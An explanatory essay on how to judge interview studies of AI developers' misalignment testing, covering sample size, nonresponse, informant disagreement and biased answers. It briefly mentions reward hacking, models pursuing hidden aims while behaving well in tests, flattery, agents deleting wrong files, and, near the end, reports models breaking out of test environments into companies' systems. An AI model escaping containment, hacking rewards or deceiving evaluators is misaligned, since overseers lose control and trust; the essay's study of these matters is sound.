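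Each side is right about a different kind of claim. Whether a company tests its robots for reward hacking doesn't depend on an analyst's interpretation, so if the aim is to list the practices that engineers describe, it makes sense to count how many new ones each interview adds. But a finding such as "engineers have little awareness of misalignment" depends on what the analyst counts as awareness, and no number of interviews will settle that. Braun and Clarke suggest information power as a better guide to sample size in such research.

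### How researchers defend their sample sizes

Readers seldom get enough detail to judge whether a study included enough interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) examined 214 articles from three journals that publish health research. Only 60 (28%) gave any reason for the number of interviews. Saturation accounted for 46 of the 83 reasons given, but the researchers who claimed it did not support the claim with evidence from their own interviews. Articles in the psychology and medical journals gave reasons much more often than those in the sociology journal, which suggests that editors and reviewers influence what researchers report.

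Some of the reasons researchers gave for their number of interviews were weak. In one article, they judged 13 interviews sufficient because earlier publications had recommended at least 12. In another, they had planned to continue until saturation but stopped when they ran out of volunteers, and argued that interviewees had already begun to repeat themselves. Braun and Clarke found themselves cited as recommending at least 12 interviews for saturation, which they say they never did. They also hear from researchers who claim saturation in print because reviewers and editors require it.

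These habits are not limited to health research. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of 83 qualitative studies in journals on information systems, a field much closer to AI engineering than nursing is. None of the studies explained how the researchers had established saturation.

Such claims would be easier to check if studies published a few counts. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes, applied the 2020 procedure and reported that new codes fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth. Readers may think five interviews are too few, but they can see the basis for the claim. In *Caring Stress Management*, a study of Iranian nurses, the researchers discussed saturation after every interview, decided they had reached it after the 13th, and did two more to make sure. That is more careful than most studies, but it is harder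 for an outsider to assess than a count.

### Seven interviews in several industries

The Lund study had only seven interviewees across several kinds of industrial AI. That is fewer than in almost any of the saturation tests, and the group was probably more varied than the groups in those tests. But a study of this size can still pick up common concerns. If the seven were a random selection, a theme that 35% of people in these industries would mention had a 95% chance of coming up at least once. So the risks that Gupta and colleagues report probably include most of those that people in industry readily talk about.

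Seven interviews are too few to compare industries. If two of the interviewees work on autonomous systems, a concern that 30% of such people would mention has only a 51% chance of coming up among them. With three, the chance is 66%. If the interviewees who work on autonomous systems mentioned reward hacking and the others did not, the difference could easily be due to chance. Van Rijnsoever argues that researchers who compare groups need to reach saturation in each one.

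The finding that firms make little use of dedicated misalignment testing is harder to judge, because a small study is especially likely to miss rare practices. If 10% of industrial firms ran such tests, a random sample of seven firms would have a 48% chance of including none of them. If only half the people at those firms knew about the tests, the chance of hearing about none in seven interviews would rise to 70%.

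A small study is less likely to miss a practice that most firms follow. If half of all industrial firms ran dedicated tests, and their engineers knew about the tests and would mention them, the chance that none of seven engineers would mention one is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. So if nobody in a small study describes a dedicated test, that is fairly good evidence that such testing is not yet standard, provided that the interviewees are reasonably typical and understand the question. But it doesn't show whether the share of firms that run such tests is 2% or 30%.

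Reaching saturation would not have justified the phrase "most organizations" either, because saturation is about how complete a list of themes is. A practice goes on the list whether one firm follows it or nearly all do.

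## Who agrees to talk and how far they speak for their firms

A researcher may know nothing about the people who ignored the invitation, even after interviewing others until nobody adds anything new. Those people may work for firms with something to hide, or they may just have been busy. The people who agree to talk usually know one part of their company well, and readers have to judge how far their accounts apply to the rest of it.

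### Twenty-five researchers out of 182

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a good test case because it reports how many people were invited. The team approached 182 AI researchers and interviewed 25 of them, or 14%, in August and September 2025. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and asked what the researchers expected from AI systems that do AI research. Some people think such systems could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one, faster than the last.

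The team found seven interviewees by searching for papers on AI-assisted research or on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, and eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier interviewees.

Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier AI company, which the authors define as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Four had worked at one in the past. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

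Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This finding reflects their opinions and doesn't show that any company is acting on the risk. It is also only indirectly about misalignment, since most interviewees worried that automated research would make every other AI risk worse.

Several of the other findings are forecasts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly for their own use. But in the results section, only 20 people clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers. Perhaps the authors counted a broader group for the abstract, but even adding the six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16.

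Everyone the team interviewed at a frontier company reported regular internal discussions about AI that improves itself, and said that their employers encouraged these conversations. One interviewee said that company leaders raised the worries themselves. This is good evidence that such discussions take place at some frontier companies. But companies may discuss a risk without testing for it, and the interviewers asked mainly about expectations, worries and possible policies, so the study provides little evidence about tests or monitoring.

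The totals also depend on how the team sorted the answers. The first author alone developed the codes. The team had Anthropic's AI model Claude classify each transcript for the main categories, which probably include the one that produced the total of 20. The authors acknowledge that they did not measure whether a second coder would have agreed.

### What "20 of 25" can mean

If their answers were coded correctly, exactly 80% of these 25 people named the risk, but it is hard to generalize from them to other researchers.

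If the 25 had been a random sample from a large population of AI researchers, the usual 95% interval for the share of that population who would name the risk would run from 59% to 93%. That range is wide, but even its low end is a clear majority. If the true share were 59%, only about one sample in 40 would include 20 or more people who named the risk. If it were 93%, about one in 40 would include 20 or fewer.

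However, the sample was not random, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how to allow for such people without guessing what they think. Their paper is about election polls, but the method is simple enough to use here. If none of the 157 would have named the risk, the share among all 182 would be

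20 / 182 ≈ 11%,

and if all of them would have, it would be

(20 + 157) / 182 ≈ 97%.

Without an assumption about the 157 people who did not take part, the interviews show only that the share lies between 11% and 97%. The range is 86 percentage points wide because 86% of the people invited were not interviewed. Inviting more people would not narrow it if the same proportion declined. With 1,820 invitations, 250 interviews and 200 people who named the risk, the range would be the same.

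Dominitz and Manski also propose a "total margin of error", which combines the effect of chance with the largest bias that nonresponse could cause. If r is the response rate and N the number of people who answered, it is

½ × √(r² / N + (1 − r)²).

Pollsters called more than 113,000 people for a New York Times/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024, and 1,532 responded. The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points, but the formula gives about 49. For the study of AI researchers, it gives 43 points either side of a central estimate of 54%, and almost none of that margin comes from having only 25 interviews.

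A pollster could fairly object that polls with tiny response rates don't miss election results by 49 points. A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer have the same views as those who don't, and pollsters can compare their past results with real votes. Dominitz and Manski therefore also calculate narrower ranges for cases where someone has partial knowledge of the people who didn't answer. For instance, if a reader assumes that between 30% and 90% of the 157 would have named the risk, the share among all 182 would be between 37% and 89%. A reader who finds 30% too low can substitute another number and recalculate the range.

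No election will show whether such an assumption is right for the AI researchers. Anyone's guess would be a poor basis for a correction, but the likely direction of the bias is easier to judge. People who take the idea of self-improving AI seriously are probably more willing to spend an hour talking about it, which would make 80% too high. But the most worried employees of a frontier company may also be the most nervous about being recognised, which would lower the figure somewhat.

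Even if all 182 people had agreed to be interviewed, the results would have described a group that the team picked mostly for their connection to the subject. A researcher who works on improving image recognition, for example, had little chance of being invited.

If a researcher asks seven randomly chosen firms whether they use a tool for detecting misalignment and none does, up to about 35% of all firms could still be using it (a one-sided 95% bound). If all seven use it, the true share could be as low as about 65%.

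Refusals also make this worse. If the researcher approached 20 firms and only the seven answered, the other 13 might all use the tool, so the share among the 20 could be anything from zero to 65%.

### How people come to be interviewed

At many companies, researchers can reach employees only through a gatekeeper, such as a manager, a press officer or a helpful contact. Who the gatekeeper picks can affect the results. For *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resources and Firm Performance*, Wright, Gardner and colleagues (2000) asked a contact at each of 16 large corporations to pass a questionnaire about personnel practices to suitable executives. Executives from the same corporation agreed with each other more than those in earlier research had. The researchers thought one possible reason was that the contacts had chosen like-minded colleagues. If a safety manager at an AI company picks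 three engineers for interviews and they all describe the same monitoring, their agreement may partly reflect the manager's choice.

Confidentiality agreements affect both who talks and what they talk about. Anonymity makes it harder for an employer to find out who spoke, but it doesn't release the employee from the agreement. An employee may feel free to tell an interviewer that automated AI research is dangerous, but not to describe a test the company ran or its results. Interviews at frontier companies are therefore likely to produce more opinions than descriptions of practice, even when the interviewer asks for both.

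Former employees may be freer to talk, though some will still be bound by agreements they signed. They describe the company as it was when they left, and those who left unhappy may remember it differently from people who stayed.

In snowball recruitment, researchers ask each interviewee to suggest others. This is often the only way to reach people who would ignore an email from a stranger. But people tend to know others who think as they do, so the sample can come mostly from one circle of acquaintances. Field and colleagues sensibly tried to prevent this by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. They did find sceptics, but interviewees can only suggest sceptics they have heard of. The team also found people through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains researchers in AI safety and funded the study. The programme's contacts are presumably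 more worried about AI than most researchers are.

The people a study calls "practitioners" may be mostly students. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 "AI practitioners" about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. Their table of participants lists 17 students (15 PhD students, an undergraduate and a high-school student), two research engineers, a research scientist, a postdoctoral researcher and an entrepreneur.

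Including students was proper because the researchers wanted to study people who create or reuse red-teaming prompt sets, and students do a lot of that work. But someone who reads only the word "practitioners" will probably picture employees who test commercial products.

The mix of participants results from how the team recruited them. The team searched two public platforms for red-teaming datasets and papers, and identified 107 suitable people. It ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited the top 76. This method could not find people who attack unreleased models inside a company and publish nothing. Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. With such small numbers, that difference could easily be due to chance, but people from industry were already scarce among those invited.

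Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say they used interviews partly because they had little opportunity to watch red teaming directly. Companies often do it in confidential settings, and academics tend to keep their projects private until they publish. Interviews also let the team reach people in eight countries and ask about the reasons for decisions. To discourage idealised accounts, the researchers read each participant's published work beforehand and asked about it. These are good reasons to use interviews, but confidentiality also keeps some of the best-informed people from taking part.

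Field and colleagues also give their participants a flattering label, "leading researchers", although five of the 25 were PhD students, one of them in a neighbouring scientific field. A student who has published an important paper on self-improving AI may well know more about it than a professor who hasn't. But the total of 25 combines different kinds of evidence, such as students' answers about the future of AI and company employees' answers about internal discussions.

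### From one person to a whole firm

Before each interview, Field read participants a statement that they were answering from their own perspective and not necessarily for any organisation. But the paper reports that participants generally thought their colleagues and organisations held similar views, and takes this to suggest that the answers reflect "broader institutional positions".

An employee may be wrong about what colleagues think, particularly at a company with thousands of staff. Even if most staff do share an opinion, leadership sets the company's position, which may be different.

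A key informant is a person whose answers researchers take to describe a whole organisation. Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting interorganizational research using key informants*, observed that researchers on relations between firms still tended to use one informant per firm, although others had long recommended using several. The paper looks at how to choose informants and how to get them to agree with one another, two problems that may have discouraged researchers from using more than one.

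Choosing whom to interview is hard because there may be no single person who knows the answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a failed misalignment test has ever delayed a release. The engineer who ran the test knows the model failed. The product manager knows the release was two weeks late but thinks a billing problem caused the delay. A lawyer who advised on the delay may know the real reason but can't discuss it. All three could answer honestly and still give the researcher different accounts.

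*Measurement Error in Research on Human Resource Decisions and Firm Performance* (Gerhart, Wright and colleagues, 1998) measured how much informants disagree. The researchers surveyed 41 personnel managers, mostly vice-presidents and directors, at 12 large firms. Each manager estimated what percentage of the workforce was covered by each of a list of practices, such as formal performance appraisals and employment tests. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between firms with the differences between people at the same firm. It is close to 1 if colleagues give the same answer and firms differ, and close to 0 if colleagues agree no more than managers at different firms do.

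The average was 0.16 for practices affecting managers and professionals and 0.20 for those affecting hourly workers. So managers at the same firm, describing their own area of work, were only slightly more consistent with each other than with managers at other firms. They agreed much more closely on the number of employees per member of the personnel staff (0.83), which many firms calculate routinely. This suggests that an AI company's employees would be more reliable about something the company counts and circulates, such as the number of alerts last month, than about how widely teams use a particular test.

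People in different jobs agree even less. Gerhart and colleagues also asked line managers, who run the business units, how effective the personnel department was. They estimated that the answers of one personnel manager and one line manager at the same firm would correlate at only about 0.26.

Mark Huselid and Brian Becker, who had used single informants in their own research, objected to these results. They argued that the firms were unusually large and varied, and that adding the answers of less knowledgeable people to those of a well-informed senior executive would make the data worse. Wright and colleagues responded with new studies of smaller or more uniform organisations. In one, they compared the answers of personnel directors at banks with those of employees who held the jobs in question, and again got an average of 0.16. In another, 3,445 employees at 33 units of a food-service company,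 each with about 500 staff, answered questions about their own jobs. The average for a single employee was again 0.16, but averaging the answers of about 18 people in the same kind of job raised it above 0.7, the conventional minimum.

The personnel directors and employees at the food-service company agreed fairly well on whether workers could earn individual bonuses (a correlation of 0.64), but much less on whether applicants had structured job interviews (0.11). The researchers could not tell whether the directors were correctly describing policies that nobody followed or didn't know what went on. An interviewer who hears about a testing policy from an AI company's head of safety has the same difficulty.

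This evidence is ambiguous, since an intraclass correlation can be low either because colleagues disagree or because all the firms are alike. When Gerhart and colleagues asked about the personnel budget as a share of revenue, nearly everyone answered zero, so colleagues agreed almost perfectly, yet the correlation was 0.01. Wright and colleagues saw the food-service company as close to a best case for agreement because its units were so similar, but that similarity may have lowered the correlation. Likewise, if no AI company had a certain test and every employee correctly said so, the employees would look like useless informants by this measure.

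Even so, single informants do badly in too many of these studies for this to be the whole explanation. *Using Single Informants to Study Group Choice* measured something different, how well informants predicted 104 purchasing decisions by groups within organisations, and also found that several informants did significantly better than one. Purchasing and personnel practices are also familiar subjects. Employees gave conflicting accounts of how their employer conducts job interviews even though they had all been through one, and few employees have ever seen a misalignment test.

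Still, Huselid and Becker have a point about knowledge, and it matters more for some questions than for others. If one engineer describes running a test for reward hacking last Tuesday and four others have never heard of it, the first engineer's account is stronger evidence, and averaging the answers or taking a vote would be a mistake. No one person is so clearly the best placed to know how seriously the company treats the results, so several views are more useful for a question like that.

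### Colleagues who think alike

Interviewing several people at each firm helps a researcher understand that firm, but it is a less efficient way to learn about an industry. Colleagues have the same managers and hear the same company news, so one interview partly predicts the next. Interviewees in the study by Field and colleagues suggested that people with similar affiliations tend to think similarly.

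Medical researchers meet the same problem when they run a trial by assigning whole clinics to a treatment. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Here n is the average number of people per group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated people who would provide as much information.

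Suppose a researcher interviews 25 people, five at each of five firms, and answers from people at the same firm have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is 25 / 3 ≈ 8.3. The 25 interviews therefore give about as much information about the industry as interviews with eight people at eight different firms.

| Interviews | Firms | Correlation within firms | Effective sample size |
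|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 | about 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5 | about 9 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.5 | about 17 |

Doubling the number of interviews at the same five firms adds less than one person's worth of information. However many people the researcher talks to there, the effective sample size can't exceed 5 / 0.5 = 10. Adding five more firms doubles it. (The formula assumes that the five firms are a random selection from many. A researcher who cares only about those five has no need to generalise beyond them.)

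The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, and the right value depends on the question. If it were 0.16, as in the personnel studies, the 25 interviews would give about as much information as 15 independent ones. That would make the industry average easier to estimate, but each person would be a poor guide to their own firm. If the correlation were close to 1, one informant per firm would be enough.

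Readers need to know how many firms a study covers to make even a rough adjustment. The seven frontier employees whom Field and colleagues interviewed came from at most five companies, and the paper doesn't report how many worked at each. Likewise, if the seven interviewees in the Lund study came from only three firms, "most organizations" could mean just two firms.

### Responsible employees at an irresponsible company

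Vojta Kovarik argues that even knowing what all of a company's employees think might not be enough to understand the company. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many members who worry about AI, he describes how a company could take a risk that virtually every employee would prefer to avoid.

He imagines a company with two options. One has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. The other is certain to cost the company 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would choose the first, because in financial terms the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Almost any employee who knew the numbers would choose the second. Kovarik suggests several ways in which the company might get its way:

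- It hires people who sincerely underestimate the danger. If applicants' estimates vary widely, the company can end up with staff who all think the risk is acceptable, even if nobody set out to select them for that.
- It replaces anyone who objects. If the work will go ahead regardless, each employee may see little point in being the one who loses a job over it.
- It divides up information. If people can recognise the danger only by putting three facts together, and three separate teams know one fact each, nobody may recognise it.

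If the company has hired in this way, a researcher could interview every employee, get candid answers and still hear only reassurance. If it has divided up information, the researcher might notice a danger that no employee had seen, but only by asking all three teams the right questions.

Kovarik's argument is conjecture. He believes that these mechanisms play some role at real AI companies, but he offers no data on how much. He calls his list an "existence proof" and says he would like to know which mechanisms operate and what their overall effect is. For all he knows, they could make companies more responsible overall. His argument is a good reason not to infer a company's conduct from the good intentions of its staff, but it is not evidence that any particular company behaves badly.

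In the comments, an OpenAI employee agreed with parts of it. They called selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction from AI refuse to join the company. But they doubted that divided information explains much, since not many people would become worried if they knew more. In their view, teams at any large company fail to talk to each other by default, and changing that takes effort from management.

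Another commenter suggested instead that employees may support a risky decision because they think a less responsible company would take their company's place if it went bankrupt. In that case the company isn't overriding its employees' wishes. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe this about their own employer, since they can't all be right.

The OpenAI employee also guessed that the vast majority of people there do not regard extinction from advanced AI as a serious possibility. That is hard to reconcile with the study by Field and colleagues, in which interviewees said people at frontier companies often discussed where self-improving AI might lead and were encouraged to do so. Both accounts could be accurate. People who agree to be interviewed about intelligence explosions probably work near colleagues who also like to talk about them, while someone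 elsewhere in the same company may never hear the subject mentioned.

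## Whether interviewees' answers can be taken at face value

Even a well-placed engineer who remembers events accurately can give an interviewer a misleading answer. The two may mean different things by the same word, or the engineer may understand the question but prefer not to answer it in full.

### What "AI safety" means to developers

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software with models that others trained, and asked them about "AI safety" without defining it. Each interview lasted about an hour. The team analysed 16 of them, because two people gave no useful answers. Thirteen of the 18 came from the 667 people the team had contacted through Hugging Face, a website for sharing trained models, and the other five were professional contacts. Only two of the 16 worked on systems whose failure could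 kill someone or do serious damage.

Gao and colleagues opened their interviews by asking developers, "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?" One developer talked about answers that break local laws or offend people. Another listed attackers who trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or steal its data, programmers who paste faulty AI-written code into a system, racist output, and hallucination, in which a model makes things up. A third mentioned privacy and whether documents supported the model's answers. Gao and colleagues report that developers consistently took the question to be about concrete engineering failures like these, so the team wrote about "AI failures" instead of "AI safety".

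A racist reply counts as misalignment in the broad sense, but many AI safety researchers worry more about a model that pursues unintended aims, perhaps while behaving well in tests. None of the three developers mentioned anything like that.

The developers didn't mention unintended aims, but this is poor evidence that they don't think about them. Gao and colleagues were studying direct, technical harms, so when someone turned to carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewer steered the conversation back. The study is still good evidence of what these developers think of first.

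The interviewees' use of the term also shaped the rest of the study. The team used the interviews to define eight types of failure, then used those types in its survey and to sort recorded AI incidents. None of the eight is about unintended aims. The researchers would probably have filed a case of reward hacking under "reliability and robustness", which covers about half of the incidents. The results therefore would not show misalignment even if some of the incidents involved it.

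The word "monitor" is just as ambiguous. Seven of the 16 developers said they monitored what went into and came out of their models. If an interviewer asked engineers whether they monitor for misalignment, "yes, we monitor for that" could refer to any of these:

| What the engineer has in mind | What it might catch | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard of errors and response times | A model that stops working | A model that works smoothly towards the wrong aim |
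| A filter for insults and personal data | Racist replies and some leaks | An agent that politely deletes the wrong files |
| Staff who read customers' complaints | Failures that customers notice | Behaviour that customers enjoy, such as flattery |
| A second model that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning | Actions that go against the user's wishes | Anything the second model also overlooks |

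Four engineers could all truthfully say that their firms monitor for misalignment but mean different things by the word, so a researcher who counted four firms that monitor for it would be badly wrong. Some managers may not even connect a question about alignment with AI, because in many offices "alignment" means that departments agree on their goals.

### Why people shade their answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. An engineer might do this to impress the interviewer, which psychologists call self-presentation. Another might like the company and not want to embarrass it, while a third might be willing to embarrass it but afraid of being fired.

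Anonymity helps with some of these motives more than others. An engineer who is afraid to be candid may speak more freely if the researchers promise not to name them. An engineer who is loyal to the company may still hold back if readers will know which company it is, as they do in the study of IBM's developers. The promise does little to stop an engineer from trying to impress the interviewer, who hears the answers anyway.

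Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer a more general theory. They argue that a sensitive question distorts someone's answer only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The person has somebody in mind whose reaction matters, such as the interviewer, a spouse, the government or an employer. It can also be the person's own conscience.
2. The person thinks this somebody could find out the answer, or guess it.
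3. The person thinks they know which answer this somebody would prefer.
4. The person thinks that giving a different answer would have a cost, for themselves or for others.

An engineer who trusts a university researcher's promise of anonymity may not meet the second condition with respect to the employer, but may meet all four if the engineer is talking on a company laptop and suspects that the firm records calls.

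The theory also explains why the bias can go in either direction. An engineer talking to an AI safety researcher may exaggerate how much the team worries about misalignment. The same engineer might play down the team's testing among colleagues who pride themselves on releasing products quickly.

### Questions that hide the answer

Survey researchers have invented ways of asking sensitive questions so that nobody can tell what any one person answered. The best known are randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, and the list experiment.

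In a common version of randomised response, everyone secretly rolls a die before answering. Suppose a researcher asks 600 engineers whether they have ever released a model that failed a safety test. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone, because the person may only have rolled a one. If 180 engineers say yes, about 100 of them will have said it because they rolled a one. The other 80 or so come from the roughly 400 who answered truthfully, so the researcher can estimate that about 20% of the engineers (80/400) have released such a model.

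In a list experiment, people report only how many items on a list apply to them. The researcher gives half of them a list of harmless items and the other half the same list with the sensitive item added. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of Kenyans after the 2007 election. One group got a short list of harmless items, such as seeing campaign posters nearby or meeting a politician. A second group's list also included having voted for someone because of a gift of money. The published counts give an average of 1.73 items for the short list and 1.96 for the longer one. The difference suggests that about 23% had voted for someone because of money, clearly more than admitted it when asked directly. A third group's extra item was having received money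 from a party or politician. For this item, the list experiment gave about 20%, close to the result of the direct question. So people were apparently willing to say that a politician had given them money, but not that it had influenced their vote. An engineer might likewise admit that a manager pressed for an early release, but not that the team gave in.

These methods need far more people than an interview study has, because they protect people by adding noise to their answers. For a list experiment with N people, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is

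√[(π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)].

Here π is the true share, V is the variance of the number of harmless items people report, and C is the covariance between that number and the sensitive item. Blair and colleagues found that V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025 in past studies. If the true share is a half, the top of the fraction is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35. With 25 people, the standard error is

√(3.35 / 24) ≈ 0.37,

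or 37 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an estimate of 50% would be compatible with any share from zero to 100%. With seven people, the standard error is 75 points. The version with the die does better, but if the true share is 20%, its standard error is still about 14 points with 25 people and 26 with seven.

A small study would therefore usually do better with a direct question, even if some people lie. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even point for a survey of 1,000 people at a bias of 5.6 percentage points in direct answers. Below that, the direct question typically gets closer to the truth. By the same formulas, the break-even point is about 37 points with 25 people. With seven people it is 79 points, but if the true share is a half, a direct question can't be wrong by more than 50.

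An interviewer would also be unable to follow up. For example, an interviewer who didn't know which engineers had released a model after a failed test couldn't ask them why.

### How much people hold back

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 264 list experiments on subjects where researchers had expected people to misreport. According to the corrected figures, people underreported things they might want to hide by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and overreported by an average of 12 points things that made them look good. They overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points, but there was little sign that they hid racial prejudice. Blair and colleagues conclude that the bias is typically below 10 points.

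This is reassuring for someone estimating how common a behavior is, but less so for an interviewer. Suppose 10% of engineers have released a model after it failed a safety test, and half of them deny it. Asking directly would then give an estimate of 5%, which is only five points too low, but an interviewer could expect false denials from half of the engineers who had done it.

Blair and colleagues cite an analysis by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, which found that between 30% and 70% of people whose drug use had been clinically confirmed underreported it. In their 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan conclude that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation, including whether people have anything embarrassing to report. Unlike the confirmed drug users, most people in a general survey may have nothing embarrassing to report,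 which makes the average bias look small.

Professionals may be more candid about their own work, or at least about minor misconduct in it. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a survey asking 2,155 American psychologists whether they had ever used any of ten questionable research practices. They promised everyone a donation to charity, and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by an algorithm that used people's answers about themselves and their predictions about others.

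This incentive increased some admissions. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, although so few people admitted it that the difference could be due to chance. Admissions changed little for practices that most psychologists considered defensible, such as leaving some measures out of a paper, which more than 60% admitted with or without the incentive.

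The answer options also affected how much people admitted. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, the same researchers asked about 25 practices. People who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Apparently some people who had done something once or twice thought they could fairly answer no. An engineer who has skipped a safety test once may likewise answer no to "Do you skip tests?" and believe the answer is honest.

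In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) argue that the main survey of these practices made psychologists look worse than they were. Many of its questions were ambiguous. Someone who admits to not reporting every measure may have hidden an inconvenient result or left out dozens of routine checks that no journal would print. People also tend to feel uncooperative if they answer no to every item on a list, so some may say yes to an item that hardly applies.

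Their main objection is that the share of people who have ever done something doesn't measure how often it happens. Nearly everyone has told a lie, for example, but most statements are true. They surveyed 1,138 German psychologists, reworded most of the questions to make them clearer, and asked those who admitted a practice how many of their published findings it affected. 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only about 10% of findings overall. Across the ten practices, the share of people who admitted a practice was about five times its estimated frequency.

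Fiedler and Schwarz are right that the two figures answer different questions. But their lower figure also depends on self-reports, and people may understate how often they do something they have just admitted. Which figure matters more depends on the practice. If a company releases hundreds of minor updates a year, it is useful to know how often its engineers skip a test. But releasing a dangerous model untested even once could matter more than all the times the company followed the rules.

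### Practised speakers

Some interviewees talk to outsiders as part of their job. In political science, an elite interview is one with someone who has power or rare knowledge, such as a minister, judge or lobbyist. A head of safety at a frontier developer fits this description, and so do some engineers, because their knowledge is rare.

In a 2002 article on elite interviewing, the political scientist Jeffrey Berry warned that interviewees have no obligation to be objective or truthful. They also have their own reasons for agreeing to an interview. A head of safety, for example, may want to reassure regulators, attract job applicants or respond to a rival's announcement. They have probably answered the obvious questions many times, so a fluent answer may show only that they have practised it.

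Powerful interviewees can also insist on approving quotations before publication. This can prevent mistakes, but it can bias a study even if the wording stays the same. For example, a manager might approve nine routine remarks but withdraw an admission that nobody had read last month's test results. The published quotations would all be accurate, but the most informative one would be missing. Readers would not know that anything had been removed unless the researchers reported how many remarks interviewees had withdrawn.

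The interviewer also depends on the company. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a researcher who offends one may not get another interview there. This could lead researchers to ask gentler questions or write milder conclusions, perhaps without noticing. The effect is hard to measure because transcripts don't show which questions a researcher avoided. Someone writing a single dissertation may care less about being invited back than someone whose career depends on access to these companies.

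Researchers could at least tell readers about these conditions, but many don't. Tuncel (2025), in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, examined 145 elite-interview articles published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023. Many omitted essential information about who the interviewees were, how the researchers recruited them and why they chose them. Articles with an appendix reported this information much more fully, and reporting improved over time. Most articles also used other evidence. Of those that used only qualitative methods, just 10% relied on elite interviews alone.

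### When someone resigns

Former employees may have reasons to tell a one-sided story. Someone who has given up a good job has to explain why, to themselves and to others, and the explanation is more convincing if the company was bad. Others stay friendly with former colleagues or hope to work in the industry again, which may make them too kind.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how hard such testimony can be to assess. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the social media post announcing his departure, in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

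A critic could say Coxon was no longer a neutral witness, because he was urging other researchers to consider following him. Some sceptics also think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's reply that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Both suspicions are reasons to look for other evidence, though neither shows that he was wrong.

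Still, unlike participants in most interview studies, he gave his name and named the companies, so people who know them can contradict him in public. He had also worked at both, whereas most interviewees can describe only one employer from the inside.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their support is valuable because they had no departure to justify. But it isn't fully independent, since they were replying to Coxon and may have formed their views in the same discussions as he did.

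Some of the claims made by Coxon and the colleagues who backed him are easier for outsiders to check than others. Marks mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced such incidents that summer. A well-designed anonymous survey could test whether senior staff are more worried than junior staff. It is harder to check whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, but a company that had one could publish it. Nolan notes that both companies must disclose their risks in a prospectus before they sell shares to the public, so readers can compare what employees say with what the companies tell investors.

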